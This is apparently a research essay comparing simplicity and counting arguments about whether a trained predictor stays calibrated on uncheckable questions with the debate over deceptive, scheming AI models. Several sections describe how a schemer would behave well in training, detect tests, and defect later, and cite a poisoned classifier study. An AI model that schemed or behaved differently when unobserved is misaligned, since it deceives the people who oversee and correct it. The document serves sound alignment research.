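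At random initialisation, the probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows as 2^K. A function of 20 bits is about 2^40 times as likely as one of 60 bits, but there are about 2^40 times as many functions of 60 bits. The network is therefore about as likely to start at one level of complexity as at another. The probabilities of exceptions to a calibrated rule added up in the same way under an efficient code, so a network with exactly this bias would not give million-to-one odds against all the exceptions combined.

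The bias is still strong enough to make learning possible. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test, as expected from counting alone. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. The function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

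Other features of networks might have explained this success, so the researchers also varied the bias. In networks whose units have an S-shaped response, widening the spread of the initial weights leads to a "chaotic" regime, where small changes to an input can greatly change the output. The bias is weaker there, though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the weaker bias no longer offsets the growing number of complex functions, and the networks did much worse on simple targets. Even a slight weakening matters. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions at one level of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those 100 bits simpler.

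This is good evidence against treating all functions that fit the data as equally likely, and against worrying much about arbitrary exceptions with long descriptions. It is not direct evidence about calibration, because Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its yes-or-no answers, so a network that gives a claim a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

### Whether good solutions fill more of the space

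A bias at random initialisation matters only if it survives training. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Mingard and colleagues combined each function's probability at initialisation with its chance of fitting the data, and could then predict fairly well how complex the functions found by SGD would be. This agrees with the "volume hypothesis", which says that SGD finds networks that do well on new data mainly because they occupy more of the parameter space than other networks that fit the training data.

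One can test the hypothesis by drawing random settings until some fit the training data perfectly, then comparing the resulting networks with trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this with 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. The random networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly. Networks trained with SGD scored 83.6% when they started from the unusual initial weights of an earlier study that supported the hypothesis, but 96.3% when they started from standard weights. Running SGD on the random networks improved almost all of them, although they already fitted every training image. In this experiment, SGD found networks that are rare among those that fit the training data.

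Their method works only with very little data, because a function chosen at random has one chance in four billion of correctly labelling 32 images from two classes. They used at most 32 images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used more data and a method from molecular physics that estimates how much of the parameter space has a given training loss and test performance. On four tasks, with networks of up to a million parameters, the typical low-loss network performed at least as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. Its advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000 units.

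Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They studied networks with 75,958 to 151,862 parameters, each restricted to two values, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. Because drawing random networks until one fitted 600 images would take far too long, they ran a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that look rare so far. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, how strongly it had to favour each combination shows how many networks have it.

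The results below are for their smallest network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, and "gradient descent" is the average after training that uses the whole dataset at each step.

| Images | Training set size | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
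| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The advantage of gradient training, measured in percentage points, generally shrank as the data grew, though in a few cases it rose again between 300 and 600 images. On handwritten digits, it shrank partly because both the random and the trained networks made fewer errors, but the ratio of their errors rose. The random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

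Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. They note that their networks differ from modern ones in scale and in having weights that take only two values. Uncheckable questions have no labels at all, so the case with little data may be the closer comparison. In that case, the volume of parameter space was a poor guide to what training finds.

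Peleg and Hein's result also matters for the safety bound for Scientist AI, which depends on training not making dangerous predictors much more common than they were at initialisation. Their experiment shows that training with SGD can strongly favour networks that are rare among random networks, although the ones it favoured were good and the comparison did not hold the loss fixed, whereas the bound does.

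### The volume around one trained network

Another approach starts from a finished network and estimates how much of the parameter space behaves almost exactly as it does. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, move away from the trained parameters in random directions and measure how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to calculate what they call the local volume. This volume can also serve as a measure of description length, since a network that has probability 2^(−L) of being drawn at random takes about L bits to specify.

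The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. The volume shrank during training, as one would expect if the model's description was getting longer.

In their most relevant experiment, Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. This network resembles a predictor that is calibrated only on checked questions. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than an ordinary network, even when measured on training images, where the two networks behaved alike. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps.

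This supports the idea that hidden failures make a function longer to describe. But the poisoned network had to fail on particular images, and if those images share no recognisable feature, the exception takes a long description. A network that failed only on images with a blue border would be a better model of a predictor that is wrong only about motives, because both exceptions can be described briefly.

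The method is also too coarse to detect a short exception. Finding 20 extra bits in 1.2 billion would require accuracy of about one part in 60 million. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simplest version of their estimator usually gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Their improved version comes closer, but they do not know how close. They hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect hidden behaviour in models.

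### Testing on more of the same

In the experiments with random and trained networks, the test items came from the same source as the training items. Mingard and colleagues split the 128 inputs into two halves without regard to what the inputs meant, and the image studies trained and tested networks on digits. A good score shows that training extends a pattern to similar cases, but uncheckable questions differ systematically from checked ones. Pakman and colleagues point out that "generalizing well" depends on which new cases one has in mind, not only on the training set.

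Suppose the first input of the seven-input network shows whether people can check a question, and the network is trained only on the 64 combinations where they can. We can write a function's answers as a string, with the answers to checkable questions first. If the function ignores the first input, the second half of the string repeats the first half, which adds very little Lempel-Ziv complexity. If it answers "no" to every uncheckable question, the second half is 64 zeros, which also adds very little. Both functions are simple and fit the training data. Success on a random half of the inputs doesn't show which of them training would produce.

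### When the simple rule is the wrong one

Networks often learn a simple rule that works in training and fails elsewhere. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with naming this "shortcut learning". One of its examples is BERT, a language model that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking for shared words. By that rule, "the clerk thanked the judge" would follow from "the judge thanked the clerk".

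*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish two classes of combined images. Each image in one class joined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did the same. If the developers had wanted a truck detector, the training record would have looked perfect, but the network would have classified a truck next to a 0 as a car.

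*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can rely on simple features even when complex ones predict better.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices by description length. In their account, a learner picks the model with the lowest total of

L + N × D,

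where L is the length of the model in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode each label because the model is imperfect. Suppose a sound rule is 1,000 bits longer than a shortcut but saves 0.05 bits per example. The learner should then switch to the sound rule after 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable cue to the label, and the networks changed from one cue to another much as it predicted.

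If the shortcut and the sound rule predict checked answers equally well, no amount of data will make training switch from the shortcut to the sound rule. This can easily happen with calibration. Suppose 90% of the widely repeated claims that people check are true, but only 60% of widely repeated claims about motives are. A predictor that gives every widely repeated claim a 90% probability is calibrated on the checked claims and overconfident about motives. Like an evaluation simulator, it has no exception clause. A better rule would also depend on whether the sources were in a position to know. Enough data would favour this longer rule if it gave sharper answers on checked questions, but not if it only improved answers about motives.

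More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues show that a learner with enough examples may adopt complicated cues that reveal where an example came from, and then fail on examples from a new source. The cues in their experiment were small watermarks. If a predictor learned from judges' verdicts, the style of a question might reveal which judge would answer it, and with a large dataset the predictor might learn each judge's habits. A preference for simple functions helps because it delays the change to the more complicated rule.

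*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has long resisted solution, a simple rule that does well on it, even on held-out tests, is probably a shortcut. It proposes using a small network to find shortcuts, since whatever such a network can learn about a hard problem is suspect. This reverses the usual advice to prefer simple rules, and it is relevant here because estimating people's hidden motives is a hard problem. But it only gives a reason to distrust a simple rule for answering the questions, and doesn't show that a long and accurate rule needs exceptions.

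### Simple in a network and simple in English

A calibrated network isn't simple just because "calibrated on every question" is a short phrase. The experiments measured the complexity of functions from inputs to outputs, and ranking those functions by the length of their English descriptions can give quite a different order. The phrases "yes if both inputs are 1" and "yes if exactly one input is 1" are about equally short, but in the network with 27 settings, one setting computes the first function and none computes the second. No single unit of that kind can compute the second function, whatever its weights, so a network needs another layer to do so.

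Measures of complexity can also miss simple patterns. "Give the opposite answer if nobody can check" is a short instruction, but Lempel-Ziv complexity is lower for strings that repeat an earlier part, not for strings that reverse one, so it can count the reversed half of a string as largely new. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures of complexity broadly agree but detect different regularities, and they left open which measure best fits the regularities of the real world.

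What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that traces the bias at random initialisation to the activation function, the rule that turns each unit's total input into an output. Marty and colleagues note that a model's description length depends on the learning algorithm, whose basic operations may have knowledge of the task built in.

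As a large predictor learns, different functions become simple for it. An exception about motives is simple only once the network represents motives, and a randomly initialised network does not. The odds against such an exception therefore depend on when in training it could arise, and sampling random networks cannot measure them.

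## Comparing the case with the debate over deceptive and aligned models

AI safety researchers have debated for several years whether a model that behaves well in training is aligned or deceptive, a question with the same form as the one about calibration. An aligned model behaves well because it pursues the goal its developers intended, while a deceptive model, or schemer, behaves well so that it can pursue a different goal later. Their training records can be identical, in which case the records don't change the odds between them. The same is true of a predictor calibrated everywhere and one calibrated only where people check. Both sides of the debate have used simplicity and counting arguments. Some of these arguments apply to calibration with little change, but others depend on something that a predictor may not have.

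### An intended goal, a pointer to it, or any goal at all

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers training so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Suppose the developers are training an AI system to guard the diamond in the vault. An "internally aligned" system's goal would include a complete definition of keeping the diamond safe. A "corrigibly aligned" system's goal would instead include a pointer, which is an instruction to find out what the owner wants and do it. A "deceptively aligned" system might care only about accumulating money. It would work out that the developers will keep it unchanged only if it guards the diamond, so it would guard the diamond until it could safely stop.

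The simplicity argument compares how much each system has to store. All three need a detailed model of the world that includes what the owner wants, so that part cancels. The deceptive system needs nothing about the diamond in its goal, because it can work out the right behaviour whenever it needs to. Training can therefore give it whichever long-term goal is shortest. If G is the aligned system's goal or pointer, S is the schemer's goal and W is the shared world model, a simplicity prior gives

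P(aligned) / P(deceptive) = 2^(K(S | W) − K(G | W)).

If the pointer took 60 bits and the simplest long-term goal took 10, the odds in favour of deception would be 2^50 to one, or about 10^15 to one. These lengths are invented, but Hubinger gives a reason to think a pointer could be long. "Do what you are told" might refer to the text stored in a certain computer, the words of whoever sits in a certain chair, or the wishes of the head of the company. Demanding training would include cases where these differ, and the pointer would have to be right in all of them.

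A predictor also needs something like a pointer, because some part of it must determine what its answers report. An honest predictor reports whether the claim is true, and an evaluation simulator reports the verdict its checker would give. The simulator has much less freedom than the schemer. A schemer can have any goal that passing the tests would serve, because aiming to pass them is enough to produce the good behaviour. A predictor with no such aim passes only if what it reports agrees with the checked answers. For example, a schemer could have the goal of making money, but a predictor that reported how much money each answer would earn would fail the tests. Most of the simplicity case for deception depends on the schemer being free to have whichever goal is shortest to specify, and a predictor without goals lacks that freedom.

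Hubinger's argument from simplicity also assumes that training ends at much the same function whatever route it takes, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. The evidence is mixed. Networks that learn arithmetic sometimes perform badly for a long time and then converge on the exact method. But when researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data, the models sometimes generalised in completely different ways. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously.

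If the route does matter, so does the order in which a model learns things. In Hubinger's account, a model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "move right" in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. If training perfects these substitutes before the model understands that it is in training, the model gains nothing from deception. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for complex goals, because improving the substitutes helps less and less while learning about the world continues to improve performance. For a predictor, the corresponding question is whether it learns a general way of weighing evidence before it learns which topics people check. If it already weighs evidence well on every topic, adding a special rule for unchecked questions would not improve its answers to checked ones. If it learned each topic separately, it has no general rule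 to apply to the unchecked questions.

### What a shorter goal is worth

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if they produce a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat above human level. Simplicity contributes little to that estimate. Carlsmith thinks discussions of simplicity are often too vague about what "simple" means, and separates several senses. One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it has a high prior probability. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" because it cannot explain why the probability is high.

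"Calibrated everywhere" can be simple in the trivial sense too, if its short description only reflects an assumption that exceptions are rare.

Carlsmith finds the sense of simplicity based on parameters the most useful, because it gives a reason why training would favour simpler models. A model that does one job with fewer parameters has more left for other jobs, which should improve its score. Carlsmith estimates the possible saving by supposing that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so a schemer that didn't need one of them would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer that has to appear honest still needs the concept of honesty, so it can save only on the part that directs its behaviour towards one concept rather than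 another. If there are 2^50 concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

Carlsmith concludes that a schemer's advantage in simplicity may be very small, and guesses that the extra reasoning it has to do is a substantially larger disadvantage. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for opportunities to defect, which takes computation that other models can use for the task.

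Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on how training favours simplicity. If training favours it only because spare capacity improves performance, a saving of one part in 20 billion would almost certainly make no difference. If training behaves like a prior that halves a function's weight for every extra bit, saving 50 bits increases the weight by a factor of about 10^15. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this kind of prior in small networks sampled at random, but they measured the complexity of a table of 128 answers, and nobody knows whether a pointer inside a large trained model counts in the same way.

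The 20-bit exception clause has the same problem. Under the halving prior, a particular exception is a million times less likely than no exception. If only capacity matters, the exception uses 20 parameters out of a trillion, so training would put practically no pressure against it. Someone who dismisses the simplicity argument for schemers because 50 bits is negligible therefore can't consistently trust a predictor because an exception would take 20. Most writers on deception have been more careful about this than people usually are when they call general calibration the simpler hypothesis.

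Carlsmith also argues that if training selects strongly for the simplest goal, and the path training takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal available, even one unrelated to their training. If that goal were to maximise hydrogen, even a system trained to collect gold coins would end up with it. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, partly because the path probably matters. The equivalent for a predictor would be to answer in an extremely simple way wherever training gives no feedback, such as by returning 50% every time. Developers could test for this by withholding all the answers on one topic during training. If the predictor still gave varied and sensible probabilities on that topic, training would not have simplified its answers so crudely.

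### Prediction as a goal that is easy to instil

The size of the saving also depends on how complicated the intended goal is. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) say they think it is easier to give the intended goal to a model trained to predict text or other data than to a model trained under any other promising approach they know. Most of the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive model must do too. Given a good world model, "predict what comes next" takes very little to specify, so its complexity is "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals". "Satisfy human preferences" takes more to specify, because the model must also determine whose preferences count and what would satisfy them.

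If the aligned goal takes 12 bits instead of 60 and the simplest long-term goal still takes 10, the odds in favour of deception fall from 10^15 to one to four to one. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, which could easily reverse odds of that size. Deception is also less likely because knowing that it is in training does little to improve a model's predictions of text, at least at first, and because the training objective rewards each prediction separately rather than any long-term result. But Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a model that predicts people well must contain machinery for long-term planning, which training might later lead the model to use for its own goals.

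This is the closest link between the two debates, because Scientist AI is a predictor. It is good evidence against a hidden long-term goal, but it gives less support to general calibration. Hubinger and colleagues explain the reason using the idea of a "camera", meaning any process that turns facts about the world into data. A language model's camera is the whole procedure by which people write text, websites publish it and developers collect it. A model that predicts its camera perfectly can predict what the vault's picture will show and what the guard will write. Its users can ask what it would predict after various observations, but they can't directly ask it to assume that the diamond is really there.

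The simple objective is therefore to predict observations. It supports calibration about what an instrument would have recorded if someone had switched it on. Answering a question about the diamond itself also requires a map from the model's picture of the world to the meaning of the question, and that map could be complex even though the prediction objective is simple. Scientist AI's design includes the truth of each claim as a hidden variable. This makes it more useful for uncheckable questions than a model that only predicts text, but it also reintroduces something that training must specify correctly.

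A predictor's camera, meaning its rule for what the training data record, also has to generalise. "Whatever appeared on these websites from 2015 to 2022" and "whatever data stream best explains what I have seen" agree on the training data but may disagree about new cases. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a deceptive model might have an advantage here, because it can infer whichever reading gains it the most power instead of storing a rule about the camera. But it must store a way of measuring its own goal, such as a count of paperclips, so the comparison depends on which of the two takes more bits. They suggest collecting data in the simplest way possible, to keep the honest model's camera short. The same advice applies to calibration, because a predictor can learn "what the rain gauge recorded" more easily than "what three changing panels of judges concluded after discussion", and the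 simpler rule leaves fewer readings that fit the same record.

Hubinger and colleagues also plan to ask uncheckable questions, about what people would do in situations that never occur. Nobody can compare the answers with the truth, so a deceptive model could lie without being caught. They would not rely on occasional spot checks even where these are possible, since the model might recognise a check, might need only one unchecked answer to cause a catastrophe, or might take the risk of being caught. These objections apply to a system that is trying to avoid detection. If a predictor is merely overconfident about motives, a few surprise questions about known motives should reveal it.

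### The count of possible goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to counting than to simplicity. If performing well in training helps a model gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a capable model to perform well, but a model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* states the conclusion most plainly: a model picked at random from those that do what training rewards would probably be deceptive.

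If the strict form of the argument is right, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" form more compelling, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope note in their critique. In that form, the conclusion is only that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it, because there seem to be many ways for a well-performing model to be one. Carlsmith also warns that such counts can leave out how strongly training selects among goals, and that the number of possible schemers matters much less if the selection works against them overall.

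The counterpart for calibration is the uniform count of predictors, which treats each answer as a separate choice. The debate over deceptive models counts goals instead. A goal affects everything a model does, so a single wrong one can produce thousands of coordinated actions.

### The same reasoning predicts that networks never learn

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but one that only memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore far more networks that memorise, and by the counting argument, training should produce one of them.

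Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. With 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all 992 training problems right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet real networks learn to add. Training could also reach networks that do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

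The parody is even closer to the count against calibration than to the count of goals. The phrase "free to do almost anything on unseen data" exactly describes the predictors in that count, so the success of ordinary training is direct evidence against giving them equal weight. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance very well even when the test data look fairly different. That extends the evidence beyond new examples of the same kind. But Miller's team needed known answers to measure performance, so even their unusual test questions could be checked, and their results don't show that a predictor will be calibrated on questions nobody can check.

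The addition network also shows why this evidence is limited. Suppose a rival function adds correctly on the 992 training problems and returns zero on all others. Describing it requires a list of those problems, and picking out 992 random items from 100 million takes about 17,900 bits, far more than a rule for addition. Now suppose all the training problems had used numbers below 5,000. The rival "add if both numbers are below 5,000, otherwise return zero" needs only a few dozen bits more than addition. The original experiment showed that networks don't learn the rival that needs the long list, but it didn't test whether they would learn the one with the short boundary. The line between questions people can check and questions they can't is also short to describe, which makes it more like the second case.

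Belrose and Pope make a similar parody of the simplicity argument. A network that memorises its training set could return a constant everywhere else, which is simpler than giving thousands of correct answers, so a preference for simplicity should favour memorising. They reject this form of argument because its conclusion is false. But when the training data are chosen at random, the length of the list of examples the network must memorise already explains why the conclusion is false. The conclusion might sometimes be true when the training data all fall on one side of a natural boundary, and the parody doesn't rule that out.

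They also think that real inductive biases count against scheming. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, and a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. This argument is reasonable for schemers, but it barely applies to a predictor that is only somewhat overconfident about motives, because giving a probability of 98.8% instead of 90% is not a dramatic change.

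A commenter on their essay brought up a game in which the coin was at the right-hand edge during training. The system learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else, but placing the coin at random in about 2% of training episodes was enough to correct this. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the mixed episodes, yet the system learned the intended one. This is encouraging for developers who can produce cases in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behavior. They can't do this for uncheckable questions, because they don't know the right answers.

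### Which possibilities deserve equal weight

Belrose and Pope trace both the argument from counting goals and their parody about memorising to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice only because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. Applied to the angles at which a die could come to rest, it would predict that dice often balance on a corner. It would also give every event a probability of one half if the possible outcomes were "it happens" and "it doesn't".

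*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if the line's two ends are random points on the circle, one half if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is a random point anywhere inside the circle. No answer is correct until the method of drawing the line is specified.

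The chance that a predictor is calibrated on ten uncheckable claims it rates at 90% varies in the same way. It is about 1% on the uniform count, starts at 9% on Carnap's scheme, and is 50% if we treat "calibrated" and "not calibrated" as two equally likely possibilities.

These examples refute the idea that ignorance determines a unique set of probabilities, but they don't show that counts are worthless. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder, it seems reasonable to start with a low probability of guilt for any particular resident, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* allows that counts provide some evidence, and less of it the further they are from how training works. Perhaps very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly.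 Calibrated predictors could be just as rare among all predictors and still be what training usually produces.

Belrose and Pope mention the philosopher Michael Huemer's attempt to rescue the principle by applying it only to variables that explain others. If goals explain a model's behaviour, this would allow counting possible goals but not possible behaviours. Belrose and Pope don't accept the proposal, and argue that it wouldn't help here anyway, because a trained network is unlikely to have a separate "goal slot" that could be changed without changing the rest of the network. They think that talking about an AI's goals is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour.

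Huemer's rule would forbid counting a predictor's individual answers, because something inside the predictor explains them all. It would therefore rule out both the count that makes general calibration look hopeless and the illustrative figure of 10^−20,000 for a chatbot's guardrail, which comes from treating 10,000 errors as separate events. Instead, one would have to count the internal rules that could produce the errors.

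### How counting and simplicity turn into each other

Hubinger objected to the parody in a comment on the essay, arguing that one should count algorithms, not functions. Many algorithms compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them because a short program leaves more bits free to take any value. Counted this way, programs that add correctly outnumber those that memorise 992 sums, which implies that networks will learn to add. If so, the parody shows only that a counting argument has to count the right things.

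Steven Byrnes added that the counting and simplicity arguments for deception are the same argument. Leaving a bit unspecified is equivalent to counting both of its values. Suppose a model has a 10-bit slot for its goal, which allows 1,024 possible goals. One is the intended goal, and 900 would lead the model to scheme. If the bits are random, scheming is 900 times as likely as the intended goal. Specifying the intended goal takes 10 bits, but specifying "one of the goals that lead to scheming" takes only log₂(1,024/900), or about 0.2 bits. The difference of about 9.8 bits gives the same factor, since 2^9.8 is about 900.

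Another commenter asked what counting contributes once simplicity supplies the weights. Its only role is to add up those weights, which matters because people forget to do so when they compare a favoured hypothesis with a single rival.

The same method gives a surprising result for calibration. Take the 10^104 possible sets of answers to 100 uncheckable claims, and let g be a calibrated rule of L bits that covers all questions. A rival program uses g for checked questions and looks up its other answers in a table. It needs k extra bits to say when to use the table, and m bits for the contents, where m is about 346. Each such program has a weight of 2^(−(L+k+m)), and there are 2^m of them, so together they weigh

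2^m × 2^(−(L+k+m)) = 2^(−(L+k)).

All 10^104 sets of answers together have 2^(−k) times the weight of g, and this ratio doesn't depend on the size of the table. With k at 20, it is about a millionth, even for 100,000 claims. So a huge number of ways to go wrong is no reason to expect a predictor to go wrong. The ratio depends only on k, the number of extra bits needed to treat uncheckable questions separately at all, and k can be small if the predictor already distinguishes them from checkable ones.

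The count of goals doesn't cancel in the same way. A goal-directed model must have some goal, so no shorter program can leave the goal out, and the intended goal is one of many that could fill that place. A predictor, by contrast, doesn't need a separate table for uncheckable questions, since the rule it uses elsewhere already gives an answer.

A predictor does have to report something, however, so a weaker counting argument still applies. Its answers might track the truth, the checker's verdict, the view a well-informed investigator would reach, or the majority opinion of experts. If eight such targets agree on every checked question and have equal weight, the probability that the predictor tracks the truth is one in eight. That is far better than one in 10^104, but still poor grounds for trusting a guardrail. A better record of checks helps only by eliminating some of the eight, so cases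 in which the usual checker is known to be wrong are especially valuable.

### What reinforcement learning could change

The argument that prediction is a simple objective applies to models trained only to predict. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. Afterwards the model may still be a predictor, now predicting what a very helpful assistant would write, or it may have become an agent that pursues its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues find the first outcome plausible but uncertain.

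They describe two ways the second could happen. If the route through training matters, training might keep only the planning machinery that the model used to predict the assistant, and repurpose it to choose the model's own actions. If the route doesn't matter, the comparison of lengths applies again, and "Predict an assistant of exactly this kind" could take more bits than a simple goal from which the model works out what will score well. They suggest mixing ordinary prediction into later training, or penalising large departures from the original predictor.

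Even a model that remains a predictor may predict the wrong thing, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can both fit a high score. Similarly, if a predictor's calibration is in question, "what the evidence supports" and "what the grader will accept" could fit its score equally well.

More varied training would not necessarily break the tie, though it might favor general strategies over narrow habits. In a rough calculation, 10,000 training episodes split evenly among ten environments give a habit that helps in only one of them 1,000 chances to earn a reward, and a strategy that helps in all of them 10,000. If the same episodes are split among 1,000 environments, the narrow habit has only ten chances, so the general strategy's advantage grows from a factor of ten to a factor of 1,000.

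The calculation partly supports using varied topics to teach a predictor one way of weighing evidence. Variety should discourage separate habits for chemistry, sport and elections, but "work out what the grader will accept" is also useful on every topic. If the grader is always right, weighing evidence and pleasing the grader score equally, so variety doesn't favour either. If the grader makes predictable mistakes, pleasing it scores higher. Scientist AI's training does not reward the predictor for pleasing a judge, so this worry does not apply to it directly. Still, its practical training objective has to score answers about hidden facts somehow, and "give answers that score as coherent" would be useful for all of them.

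A preference for one simple rule that covers everything can lead to very different systems. Three such rules are "report what the evidence supports", "give the answer that will score best" and "do whatever serves my goal in the long run". The last can be short even though following it takes a lot of computation. None has an exception for uncheckable questions, and all three can produce a perfect record on checked ones.

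### Where the debates match and where they differ

| | Deceptive or aligned model | Checked-only or general calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Training record | Both behave well | Both are calibrated |
| What failure requires | A long-term goal, knowledge of being in training, and a plan | Only bad generalisation |
| What training has to specify | A goal | What the answers report |
| Which wrong versions pass | Almost any goal that makes passing worthwhile | Only those that agree with the checked answers |
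| Recognising checks | A schemer must judge when it can safely misbehave | An exception needs a test for uncheckable questions; an evaluation simulator does not |
| Extra computation | Planning and looking for opportunities | Often none |
| Surprise checks | A schemer may detect them or gamble | They expose the fault, if anyone knows the answers |

A schemer is much more complex than a miscalibrated predictor. It needs several abilities at once, and training might prevent any of them or researchers might detect them. A predictor can be wrong about motives simply because nothing ever corrected it. Evidence that scheming is unlikely is therefore only weak evidence that a predictor is calibrated on uncheckable questions. Evidence that a predictor is calibrated on those questions is stronger evidence that it isn't scheming, because a schemer would probably answer some of them falsely, such as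 questions about its own intentions. If a predictor were calibrated on every kind of question, its developers could ask it those questions too.

In both debates, it matters whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model that can do so has part of what it needs for scheming, and its calibration could also change between the two settings with little added complexity. A schemer uses the distinction for a purpose, whereas a predictor might just have learned to answer differently in the two settings.

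### Accepting the count in one debate and rejecting it in the other

Some people find it obvious both that most possible goals are bad and that a well-tested predictor will stay calibrated. They accept a counting argument against the aligned model but ignore one against the predictor. Their best defence is that a goal-directed model must have some goal, while a calibrated predictor doesn't need a table of separate answers. This difference justifies ignoring the 10^104 sets of answers, but not the smaller count of things the predictor's answers might report. Something has to determine what those answers report, just as something has to determine a model's goal.

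The opposite combination is to reject the counting argument about goals but still expect miscalibration on uncheckable questions. One can defend this without counting anything. Networks often fail when conditions change, and errors persist where no feedback removes them, so experience would lead us to expect some miscalibration. Scheming also requires a goal and a plan, and one may reasonably ask for evidence of those. I think this is the most defensible of the mixed positions, as long as its defenders don't also argue from the vast number of miscalibrated predictors.

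Supporters of Scientist AI's safety bound are in a different position, since they use counting to show that danger is rare. To reject the argument that most goals lead to scheming without being inconsistent, they can say that their predictor has no goal, and that training on a fixed dataset, with no reward for what its answers cause, does not encourage one to develop. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that prediction is a simple objective supports this defence. But the defence depends on the claim about the predictor's internal structure, because a single hidden goal would coordinate all the errors that the count assumes would coincide only rarely.

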